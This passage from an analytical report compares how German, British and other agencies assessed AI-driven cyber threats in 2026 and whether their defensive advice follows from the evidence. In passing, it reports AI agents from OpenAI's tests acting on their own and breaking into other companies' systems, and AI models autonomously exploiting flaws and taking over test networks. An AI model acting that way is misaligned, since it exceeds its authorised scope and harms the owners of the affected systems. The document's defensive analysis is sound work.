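Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) comes closer to providing such an assessment. It is a civilian agency rather than an intelligence service, and publishes its own measurements.

On 3 August 2026 the BSI and the Verfassungsschutz, Germany's domestic intelligence service, warned of growing dangers from powerful AI systems but also saw opportunities, according to n-tv's *Sicherheitsbehörden warnen vor Bedrohung durch mächtige KI-Systeme* (2026). An OpenAI agent had recently acted on its own, which raised new questions about such systems. The summary in OECD's *German Authorities Warn of Increased AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that attackers increasingly use AI to automate and scale attacks, which lowers barriers for them. An AI system wrote that summary, so its exact wording shouldn't carry much weight, but the judgement is close to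 that of the Five Eyes.

The BSI's annual report followed in November and covers the year to 30 June 2026. In its *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026), the BSI raised its rating of the situation from "tense" to "tense to critical". It attributed the change to developments in AI and in attacks that exploit vulnerabilities, which it said allow attacks of unprecedented volume and speed.

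| BSI measure | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable attack surface (systems an attacker could reach and misuse) | +117% |
| Scans for vulnerabilities | +57% |
| Attacks that exploit vulnerabilities | +48% |
| New vulnerabilities and weaknesses | +35% |
| New malware variants sent by email | −20% |
| BSI Cyber Index (combines attack surface, attacks and impact) | +50% |

These figures show that attackers have moved from sending malicious emails to looking for flaws in internet-connected systems, but not how much AI contributed. The BSI wrote that attackers had been moving towards exploiting such flaws for several years, and ordinary programs could scan the internet long before language models existed. A 57% rise in scans could come from AI agents, a few criminals renting more servers, or both.

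The index is even harder to connect with AI. It includes the attack surface, which grows when companies and households connect more devices, whether or not anybody attacks them. If the index were an equally weighted average of three scores that all started at 100, a 117% rise in the attack surface score alone would raise the index by 39%. The BSI also wrote that much larger ransom payments in individual cases had noticeably affected the index, and a gang can demand more money without using AI.

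Translation also makes the agencies' judgements harder to compare. In BSI's *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026), a *Bedrohung* is something like an attacker or a piece of malware. It becomes a *Gefährdung*, such as an actual attack, when it meets a weak system. The English summary uses "threats" for *Bedrohung* and "threat landscape" for *Gefährdung*. The NCSC's idea of a threat includes the weakness in the target, so both agencies can write that "the threat" has grown and mean different things.

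The BSI was more definite than earlier British assessments about what AI can do. It wrote that AI agents find vulnerabilities, develop exploits for them and combine several flaws into new routes of attack, which helps attackers get into a network and spread through it (lateral movement). The NCSC's May 2025 list of current AI uses did not include lateral movement. The BSI was writing a year and a half later, after Mythos Preview, so the two agencies may have been describing different generations of models rather than disagreeing.

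### Has exploitation risen or not?

The British and German reports from November 2026 seem to contradict each other. Germany's BSI counted 48% more attacks that exploited vulnerabilities. When Britain's NCSC published its annual review, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in flaws that companies were finding and fixing.

Both can be true. If researchers found five times as many flaws as before, a 48% rise in attacks would not have kept pace with discovery. Attackers can also use old flaws more often without touching the new ones, and one new flaw can lead to thousands of attempted attacks. Settling the question would require each agency to publish how many AI-discovered flaws attackers later used, and how soon.

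The two countries' wider trends also differ. The NCSC handled far fewer nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026 than in the year before, while the BSI judged that the situation in Germany had worsened. But the British figure counts serious cases that reached an agency, while much of the German evidence concerns attempted attacks and vulnerable systems. A country could have many more attempted attacks but fewer serious incidents in the same year if its most important organisations defended themselves better.

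The BSI's figures on speed need similar care. Criminals need only eight days on average to exploit a new flaw, according to the German news report *Lagebericht zu IT-Sicherheit*. Mandiant's average for flaws disclosed in 2023 was five days. The difference doesn't show that attackers have slowed down, because the two organisations probably chose different flaws and started counting at different points. Eight days is still short for many defenders. If they patch half of their remaining vulnerable systems each week, about 45% are still exposed after eight days.

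### Who has the advantage?

In its 2026 review, the NCSC judged that the "structural advantage" would remain with defenders. PulseAugur's *German cybersecurity agency warns of AI risks for attackers* reports that the BSI took the opposite view in June, warning that AI gives attackers a structural advantage because they gain speed, scale and automation while defenders still face practical limits. PulseAugur publishes machine-written summaries, so this is weak evidence of what the BSI meant.

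If the summary is accurate, the agencies disagree less than it seems, because the NCSC warned that defenders would have to invest to benefit from their advantage. The BSI's annual report describes what happens when they don't, with many organisations greatly overestimating their resilience and being slow to adopt even basic security measures. So the NCSC was mainly describing an advantage defenders could have, while the BSI was describing how little they use it. The British view is probably more accurate for a bank with its own security team, and the German view for a small factory.

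### What explains the differences?

This table sets the published views side by side.

| Agency and date | Evidence | Less skilled attackers | Autonomous attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes agencies, June 2026 | None cited | AI "lowers barriers" | No judgement |
| BSI and Verfassungsschutz, August 2026 | Recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic | AI lowers barriers | AI agents have exploited flaws on their own |
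| BSI, November 2026 | Counts of scans, attacks and flaws up to June 2026 | Emphasis on the volume and speed of attacks | AI can find flaws and write code to exploit them "almost fully automatically" |
| NCSC, November 2026 | Classified intelligence, industry, academic and public sources | AI multiplies what skilled operators can do: "almost certain" | Complete advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" (forecast of May 2025) |

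The agencies' judgements differ partly because they were written at different times. The Five Eyes officials wrote in June, before AI agents from OpenAI's tests broke into other companies' systems. The German agencies wrote in August, when those incidents were in the news. The BSI's November figures end in June, so they can't be used to check the NCSC's report of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September.

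The two agencies also relied on different types of evidence. The BSI mostly counted what had already happened. It made some forecasts, such as its statement that advanced AI "will significantly accelerate" the rise in exploitation, but gave no likelihoods. The NCSC mostly made forecasts with likelihoods and published fewer measurements. This makes the BSI's claims about the past easier to check than the NCSC's, but its forecasts harder to check.

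Access to models may be another reason. AISI has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable models with their filters switched off, which gives the British government evidence that the BSI would have trouble producing. But the American government's order of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as The Straits Times reported, and made no exception for America's four Five Eyes allies. CyberScoop wrote that older Claude models and open Chinese ones could already do what had prompted the order. If so, an agency without access to the restricted models could still have studied much of the danger that worried the American government.

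### Can agencies that also attack judge the threat fairly?

GCHQ and the NSA protect their own countries' computer systems and also break into foreign ones. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, reports in June 2026 suggested that Anthropic was helping the NSA deploy Mythos for offensive operations. That same month, the NSA's cybersecurity director signed a warning about malicious actors with AI.

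Guo and Li (2026), in *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*, cite the Financial Times' report that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the NSA, though it was unclear whether they assisted in active operations. One person close to the matter said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran.

Guo and Li's article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, on the day the NCSC published its 2026 review. It quoted Xiao Xinguang, chief software architect at the Chinese security company Antiy, who argued that Western countries were the ones turning AI into a weapon. In his view, the British wanted to keep the ability to attack others with AI while denying the countries under threat the right to build a deterrent. He also found it illogical that Western institutions had discovered these capabilities in their own models and then accused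 China.

The agencies' case for combining the two missions is mainly practical. An agency that intercepts attackers' messages may learn about a new tool before anyone uses it. Staff who break into networks know which defences hinder them and can tell a hospital or a power company. A purely civilian agency can count attacks on its sensors, as the BSI does, but would find it harder to learn what a foreign spy service plans for next year. The NCSC lists classified intelligence first among the sources for its latest assessment.

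The arrangement still creates a conflict. When such an agency finds a zero-day, it can tell the software's maker, which protects all the software's users, or keep the flaw secret and use it against foreign targets. AI finds more flaws, so this choice comes up more often. Secrecy also becomes riskier, because a rival with a similar model may find the same flaw.

This conflict could push public warnings in either direction. An agency might exaggerate the threat to win a bigger budget or public support for its own AI weapons. It might also play the threat down, so that foreign targets stay careless and nobody learns how much its own tools can do. The advice it publishes hinders its own offensive work to some extent. When the NCSC told British organisations to prepare for the PHP fix, anyone in Beijing could read the same advice, and GCHQ could no longer use those flaws to enter any Chinese server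 that received the fix.

An interest is a reason to give a warning less weight, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% belief in a claim. A disinterested agency would warn about it 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so a warning raises the reader's belief to 82% (0.9 ÷ 1.1). An agency with something to gain might warn 70% of the time even if the claim were false. Its warning raises the belief to only 56% (0.9 ÷ 1.6), which is much less useful but still above 50%. (All of these rates are invented.)

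Xiao and the NCSC hardly disagree about whether AI helps attackers. Xiao's complaint about Western AI weapons makes sense only if it does, and an NSA deployment of Mythos would be further evidence. People who distrust GCHQ can look at the BSI's measurements or test the claim themselves with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Antiy could run it against a simulated network and publish the result.

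The objection is much stronger against judgements about who is dangerous. Guo and Li wrote that the NCSC considered China best placed to launch AI-powered attacks on Britain, and the review also forecast that China and Russia would routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. If the reports about the NSA are right, the United States may do so before them. The NCSC has a reason to leave out allies, since its job is to assess threats to the UK, but its list is not a neutral ranking of the states that use AI to attack others.

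Xiao also accused some British politicians and agencies of supporting an American plan to let private companies carry out cyber strikes for the state. The part about the American plan has some basis. Just Security describes a presidential memorandum from the summer of 2026 that sets up a programme for authorised companies to conduct cyber operations, under government control, against foreign criminal groups. The programme excludes groups that belong to a foreign government, but if American intelligence agencies can't clearly show such a link, the companies may treat the group as a legitimate target. China could reasonably see that as a threat to organisations on its territory, even if the NCSC's forecasts are honest.

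Accusations have also come from outside Britain. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the espionage campaign of September 2025. In the summer of 2026, Taiwan announced that it had suffered a "first-of-a-kind" AI-assisted attack and suspected attackers linked to China, according to Just Security. The Israeli company Dream concluded that AI agents had carried out that attack from reconnaissance to data theft, then moved on to the government's IT suppliers. China's foreign ministry responded to earlier British accusations by saying that the country opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law.

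Taiwan, Anthropic and Dream all have interests of their own, and none has published enough for an outsider to confirm who ordered the attacks. A company can decide how quickly to install fixes without knowing this, but a government would need better evidence than the published assessments provide to decide whether to impose sanctions.

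## What do agencies tell defenders to do, and does it follow from the evidence?

Agencies mostly advise organisations to install security fixes faster, connect fewer systems to the internet, limit what an intruder can reach and retire old technology. The evidence supports all four measures, and organisations would benefit from them even if attackers did not use AI. It is less clear how far an organisation should go, for example whether it needs to install fixes within hours rather than days.

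### How the advice became more urgent

New Zealand's NCSC published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It gave senior leaders questions to ask their security teams, such as how the organisation would cope if it had to install fixes more often. It set no deadlines for technical staff, but advised them to update frequently, starting with systems exposed to the internet, and to remove unused software, divide networks into segments and watch for suspicious behaviour.

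By 18 June, New Zealand's NCSC was more pessimistic. Its *Frontier AI* (2026) told network defenders to assume that attackers will get in, because zero-days can be hard to prevent or detect and AI leaves less time to install fixes for newly published flaws. (Digital Watch attributed a June warning with the same points to the British NCSC, but was probably describing this New Zealand document.) According to Digital Watch's *New Zealand’s NCSC warns frontier AI could amplify cybersecurity risks*, the agency separately warned New Zealand government bodies that month of a "vulnerability storm", but said they could prepare by following existing security standards, without access to the most advanced models.

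Agencies are more cautious about letting AI defend a network. On 30 April, agencies from all the Five Eyes countries published Australian-led guidance on adopting AI agents, which the NSA (2026) summarised. An agent with too many permissions can do great damage if an attacker takes control of it, so the agencies recommended introducing agents gradually and under human supervision. New Zealand's NCSC advised running a code-scanning model in an isolated test environment and having staff who can filter out its false alarms.

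Martin reported that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If an attacker's agent crashes a stranger's server, the attacker loses very little, whereas a hospital's own agent could endanger patients by disconnecting the wrong machine. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, is more enthusiastic. It recommends that organisations embed AI deeply in their defences, though it acknowledges that the strongest results so far come from pilots and controlled settings. The agencies' caution therefore seems right for AI agents that can change live systems, but it is no reason to delay using AI to scan code in isolation.

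By November Britain's NCSC was responding to real attacks. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* covers software, originally built for authorised security testing, that lets AI agents carry out attacks. According to Martin, the agency wrote that attackers with these tools can take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The tools are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future ones might be stealthier.

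The most demanding advice came in a post by Peter Haigh of the NCSC on 1 December, after OpenAI's models had solved AISI's hardest range. According to KBY Technologies' summary, organisations should first disconnect anything that doesn't need to be on the internet, and install fixes on the rest "within hours (rather than days)". If nobody can scan, update or monitor an internet-facing system, its owner should plan to replace or remove it, and assume in the meantime that attackers may already be inside. Elsewhere, the NCSC recommended stronger logins, tested backups and rehearsals for an incident. It added that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date, and that open models will probably have comparable abilities during 2027.

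The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks. It was most worried about networks that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic security, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, which is mainly for essential services. This wording is much vaguer than that of the agency's formal assessments. "Possible" isn't on the probability yardstick, and "a proportion" could mean 2% of networks or 60%. A company board could reasonably decide from this to review its defences, but it couldn't work out how much to spend on them.

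This table matches the main recommendations to the judgements behind them.

| Advice | Judgement behind it | Support for that judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Install fixes faster | Attackers exploit new flaws sooner | Attackers were already getting faster before 2024, but nobody has shown how much AI has added |
| Connect fewer systems to the internet | AI finds flaws on a huge scale | Strong, from Project Glasswing and from vendors' record numbers of fixes |
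| Control access, divide the network and monitor it | AI can move through a network unaided | Strong in simulations, but nobody was defending them |
| Replace or isolate old systems | Attackers will use AI against known flaws in old technology by 2028 | A forecast, rated "highly likely" |
| Keep backups and a response plan | Some attacks will succeed | Strong, with or without AI |

### How quickly should fixes go in?

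Several governments had deadlines for installing fixes long before Mythos. In 2021 CISA's Binding Operational Directive 22-01 ordered American federal civilian agencies to fix every flaw on its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, normally within two weeks for recent flaws, though CISA could set shorter deadlines. CISA could only encourage private companies to do the same. Cyber Essentials has traditionally allowed 14 days for serious flaws. Since 2023, Australia's Essential Eight, a list of basic security measures, has included a 48-hour deadline for critical flaws in internet-facing services.

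The benefit of a shorter deadline depends on when attackers have a working exploit. The next table assumes that an organisation installs each fix exactly at the deadline and that "within hours" means six hours.

| Fix installed after | Exposed if the exploit takes 5 days | Exposed if the exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9 days | 13 days |
| 48 hours | Not exposed | 1 day |
| 6 hours | Not exposed | Not exposed |

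Patching within 48 hours instead of 14 days helps in both cases, but patching within six hours instead of 48 helps only if an exploit appears within two days. Some exploits might appear that quickly, since attackers were trying to exploit the PHP flaws even before the fix came out. An organisation can't know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit quickly. The NCSC's advice therefore makes sense for flaws that let a stranger take control of an exposed system, but it is harder to justify for every minor flaw.

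Updating quickly can also be risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike had sent it to all its online customers at once, so customers couldn't try it on a few machines first. Criminals also plant malicious code in updates. New Zealand's NCSC mentions Shai-Hulud, malware that compromised major open-source packages, in the same document in which it recommends applying updates quickly. Waiting a few days gives other people time to notice a malicious package. Organisations can apply fixes for dangerous flaws quickly and let routine upgrades wait.

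### Why exposure matters when nobody knows the flaw

An update can't protect against a zero-day, but taking a system off the internet protects it from most attackers, even if it has many unknown flaws. Suppose for illustration that each internet-facing system has a 1% chance per month, independently of the others, of containing a flaw that attackers are using. A company with 100 such systems has a 63% chance of having at least one of these flaws in a given month (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), while a company with 20 has an 18% chance. If AI raises the monthly risk for every system, disconnecting each one removes more risk.

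Organisations need to know which systems are exposed, so New Zealand's NCSC recommends starting with an inventory. It singles out administrators' login pages, old systems and the computers that control physical equipment. The British NCSC suggests moving many of the other exposed systems behind an identity check or a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that only staff can use.

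That protection has a weak point, because the VPN device is itself on the internet. The low-skilled attacker in AWS's report got in through firewalls, the kind of device that often provides a company's VPN. If a company puts 50 applications behind one neglected firewall, attackers have fewer ways in, but breaching that firewall may expose all 50 applications. The advice therefore works only if the company updates and monitors the VPN device especially carefully.

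### Slowing down an intruder

Once attackers are inside a network, access controls can slow their movement between systems. Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. A passkey is stronger because it keeps a secret on the user's device that works only with the genuine website, so an employee can't type it into a fake one. If the network is divided into segments, an intruder on a receptionist's laptop must get past another barrier to reach the payroll system.

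Such barriers didn't stop GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, but a typical run took 15.4 hours, and the NCSC thought defenders could probably detect such attacks. Barriers inside a network can be useful even if they all eventually fail, because they give defenders time to notice an intruder and respond.

How useful that time is depends on whether anyone is on duty to respond. If a model starts at 17:00, when the staff go home, a 15.4-hour attack ends at 08:24, shortly before they return at 09:00. The fastest run would end at 22:18. The company could see from its logs what had happened, but too late to stop it. To respond in time, it needs somebody on call, an outside monitoring service or software that can isolate a suspicious machine automatically, though automatic isolation brings back the risk of disconnecting the wrong machine.

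Backups help when these measures fail. An organisation that can restore its files has less reason to pay a ransom, so it should keep at least one copy that an intruder with an administrator's password can't delete. Backups don't prevent data theft, though, so they can't replace the other measures.

Old systems need different treatment because their makers may no longer publish fixes. Putting one on a separate network limits who can reach it, but suppliers often want remote access for maintenance, and an engineer may connect a laptop that has also been on the internet. Replacing the system is safer but much more expensive. The NCSC advises assuming that an unmonitored old system is already compromised. This is reasonable, since its owner has no good evidence that it isn't.

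### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Agencies sometimes recommend acting quickly even when they see no immediate danger, as they did in December 2026 over encryption. Much of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key while others are listening, and lets a device check the digital signature on an update before installing it. This is safe only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so NIST has standardised replacements based on different mathematics, known as post-quantum cryptography. Governments and companies were already moving to these standards when AI became another reason to do so.

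In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had found weaknesses in some of today's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies told the US government first. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now, but won't publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

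The US government had issued its warning three days earlier. The NSA advised owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. The NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director also said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Australian agencies also called for faster migration (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

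The British NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The agency kept its existing timetable for organisations to migrate their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines "aren't optional".

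The two agencies sound different partly because they were addressing different people. The NSA wrote for owners of military and intelligence networks, whose secrets may matter for decades. Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave similar advice to organisations with sensitive data or critical systems, but recommended "a measured approach" for most others (quoted in Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Reports of the American deadlines also differ. Otto writes that an executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin report in more detail that the most important systems must have new key agreement by 2030 and new signatures by 2031, while the whole migration can last until 2035.

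#### Why hurry if there is no immediate threat?

The main reason is that spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The NSA says adversaries are already recording them. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, and someone will be able to break the current encryption eight years from now. Every record the hospital sends with the old encryption from now on will become readable while it is still sensitive. Finishing the migration in two years instead of four would expose two years of records instead of four, but it can't protect what spies have already copied.

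Signatures carry a different risk. A forgery method that first works in 2035 can't be used to install a fake update in 2027, but it can be used on devices that are still running in 2035. Some devices have the program that checks signatures built permanently into their hardware. A pump controller of this kind, bought in 2027 and used until 2042, could accept forged updates for seven years, and its owner could do little except replace it. The NSA therefore wants buyers to demand the new algorithms at the time of purchase. From 1 January, suppliers of new equipment for American national security systems must provide them.

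The second reason is that others may find the same weaknesses. Two companies reported discoveries within months of each other, and both noted that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research. They didn't say whether they had found the same weakness, so their reports are only modest evidence that a third group could find it soon. Still, waiting for an actual attack would be a poor plan, because migration takes years and the weaknesses could become known much sooner.

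The practical advice is to find out where an organisation uses cryptography, which is often buried in old software and equipment, then rank those uses by risk and start with the ones that matter most or take longest to change. For systems that can't move yet, the NSA suggests that larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, may serve as a stopgap. It also tells operators to remove several methods it has not approved, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use. It doesn't say that anybody has broken those methods, so readers can't tell from the list which algorithms the AI models weakened.

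Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that anyone who uses reputable services and automatic updates will get the protection without doing anything. The remaining 30% may take longer to migrate than the first 70%, because it probably includes much of the old equipment that is hardest to change.

#### Can anyone check the warning?

Outsiders could verify a mathematical discovery much more easily than an intercepted message, but only if they had the details. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but advised businesses to move quickly. That is compatible with what the agencies said, because a method can weaken an algorithm without making it breakable in practice. The British confirmation adds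 less than a separate finding would, because the NCSC heard about the discovery from the Americans and referred questions about its origin to the NSA.

The parties' behaviour is better evidence. The NSA both makes and breaks codes, so when it persuades the world to abandon a weak algorithm, it gives up some of its own ability to spy. Anthropic and OpenAI benefit from looking powerful, but they are also paying to bring their own migrations forward by years. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle also supported the government's call. Their support is weaker evidence, since some of them sell migration services and making a statement requires little of them.

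The announcement was confusing because Anthropic had published separate research two days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto's report of 2 December connected the warning to that research. If the connection were real, the agencies would have been urging people to adopt standards that an AI model had just made less secure. Whitehouse and Anthropic have both since said that the warning and the research are unrelated.

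The lattice research does support another part of the advice. Anthropic found no practical way to break the new standards but said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. An organisation that replaces its old algorithms might therefore have to replace the new ones too. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility*, published on 3 December, recommends making it possible to change algorithms without rebuilding the system around them. For example, a company whose 400 programs share one encryption component can change that component instead of all 400 programs. Building systems this way costs more at first, but it is sensible if AI keeps producing unexpected mathematical results.

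### Is any of this advice new?

A sceptical IT manager could object that agencies warn of a revolutionary danger but give the same advice as before. In 2016 the NCSC was already recommending firewalls, prompt updates and limits on what user accounts can do, and it says its December advice is not new. If organisations ignored that advice for ten years, they may well ignore it again, especially if each announcement sounds like the last.

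Old advice can still be correct. Attackers with AI mostly use old weaknesses, so the old remedies still work. Supporters of the agencies can also argue that deadlines, priorities and spending have changed, a claim that is easier to test.

Deadlines have become stricter, but only to a limited extent. The "within hours" deadline is much stricter than the 14 days in Cyber Essentials, and stricter than Australia's 48 hours. But it appears in a blog post, and organisations face no penalty for ignoring it. In June, New Zealand's NCSC asked only for "frequent and timely" updates. If an agency considered a response within hours essential, it would eventually have to put that deadline into a standard that insurers and customers check.

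Priorities have changed more clearly. In April, New Zealand's NCSC asked leaders how they manage flaws, and in June it told defenders to assume that attackers will get in. In December, the British NCSC ranked internet-facing systems first and told organisations to redo older risk analyses. Suppose a company decided in 2024 to keep an unsupported server online for three more years because only a skilled attacker would bother with it. Under the December advice, it has to reconsider that decision even though the server hasn't changed.

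The evidence on spending is the weakest. In November the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed and called for urgent investment, but organisations would have to provide most of that money themselves. The government's £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield is too little to replace many old servers. It comes to less than £12 for each of Britain's more than five million businesses, though this average slightly understates the benefit because a national service can protect many organisations at once.

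The government has also cut the price of the Cyber Essentials certificate. In 2025 the smallest firms paid £320 plus VAT, so even a free certificate would have saved them only a few hundred pounds. Meeting the requirements usually costs more, for instance when a firm has to replace ten laptops that no longer receive updates. A lower price may persuade firms that already meet the standard to get certified, but it does much less for those that don't.

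So the advice has changed less than the language around it, but that is a poor reason to ignore it. Companies that already follow the older advice mainly need to carry it out faster, and the rest have a stronger reason to start than they had two years ago.

### Do the basics reduce incidents?

Cyber Essentials covers firewalls, secure settings, updates, user access and protection against malware. The British government often says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. The controls may not account for all of that difference, because organisations choose whether to get certified, and careful ones are probably more likely to do so.

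A simple example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose certification has no effect, and each year 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless ones make a claim. If 90% of certified firms and 10% of uncertified firms are careful, the claim rates are 1.9% and 9.1%, so certified firms would still make 79% fewer claims. The invented split is extreme, and the real controls almost certainly do some good, but the 92% figure probably overstates their effect. It also measures claims rather than attacks, and it mostly predates the strongest AI models.

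Evidence from attacks supports the same conclusion and is more specific. The attacker in AWS's report usually gave up on targets that had basic security measures in place. Martin quotes the NCSC as writing that best practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen in the AI-assisted attacks since September. However, the NCSC is judging its own advice, and it sees only the attacks that somebody reports. Both findings also concern attackers who had weaker models than GPT-6.2 Astra or used them less effectively.

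AISI's results give some reason for doubt, because two models took control of the Zero Energy range even though it followed many good practices. But the range lacked recent updates and people to respond to alarms, both of which the NCSC recommends, so the results don't show that the basics are useless. They suggest that an organisation can follow much of the list and still lose control of its network if it leaves out the parts that require people.

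Good evidence shows that basic measures stop ordinary attacks, including most AI-assisted ones so far. Nobody has shown that these measures would stop attacks using the best current models, and the NCSC expects similar abilities to be widely available in 2027.

### What can small organisations afford?

Some of the most useful measures are cheap. For a few hundred pounds and a few days of work, a dental practice with eight staff can turn on automatic updates, use passkeys or multi-factor authentication, delete old accounts and keep a disconnected backup. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, written for organisations in Northern Ireland, also recommends a tested plan for responding to an attack. The practice could write one in an afternoon, but would need a printed copy in case an attack locks its computers.

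Automatic updates are also the only realistic way for such a practice to install fixes within hours. The practice can't test the fixes first, but it probably wasn't doing that anyway. Renting email and file storage from a large cloud company has a similar advantage, because the provider's staff install most of the fixes. The practice then depends heavily on one supplier, and still has to manage its own passwords and permissions.

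Continuous monitoring means keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week, which takes at least five employees, allowing for holidays and sickness. Assuming each employee costs £45,000 a year, the total is £225,000. That is more than a dental practice can afford, and even a medium-sized manufacturer would find it hard to justify. Smaller organisations have to share the cost by buying a monitoring service, and they must still give that service permission to disconnect machines at night.

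Local utilities may be in the most difficult position. They are small, but a foreign state might consider them worth attacking, and they often depend on old equipment that they can't quickly replace. CSIS recommends that Congress fund security work by small businesses and critical infrastructure, including local utilities, and that technology companies contribute tools and expertise. Without such help, a small water company can follow the cheap part of the advice and disconnect what it can, but it will probably still be using some of its vulnerable controllers in 2028. The NCSC expects attackers to be using AI against that kind of technology by then.
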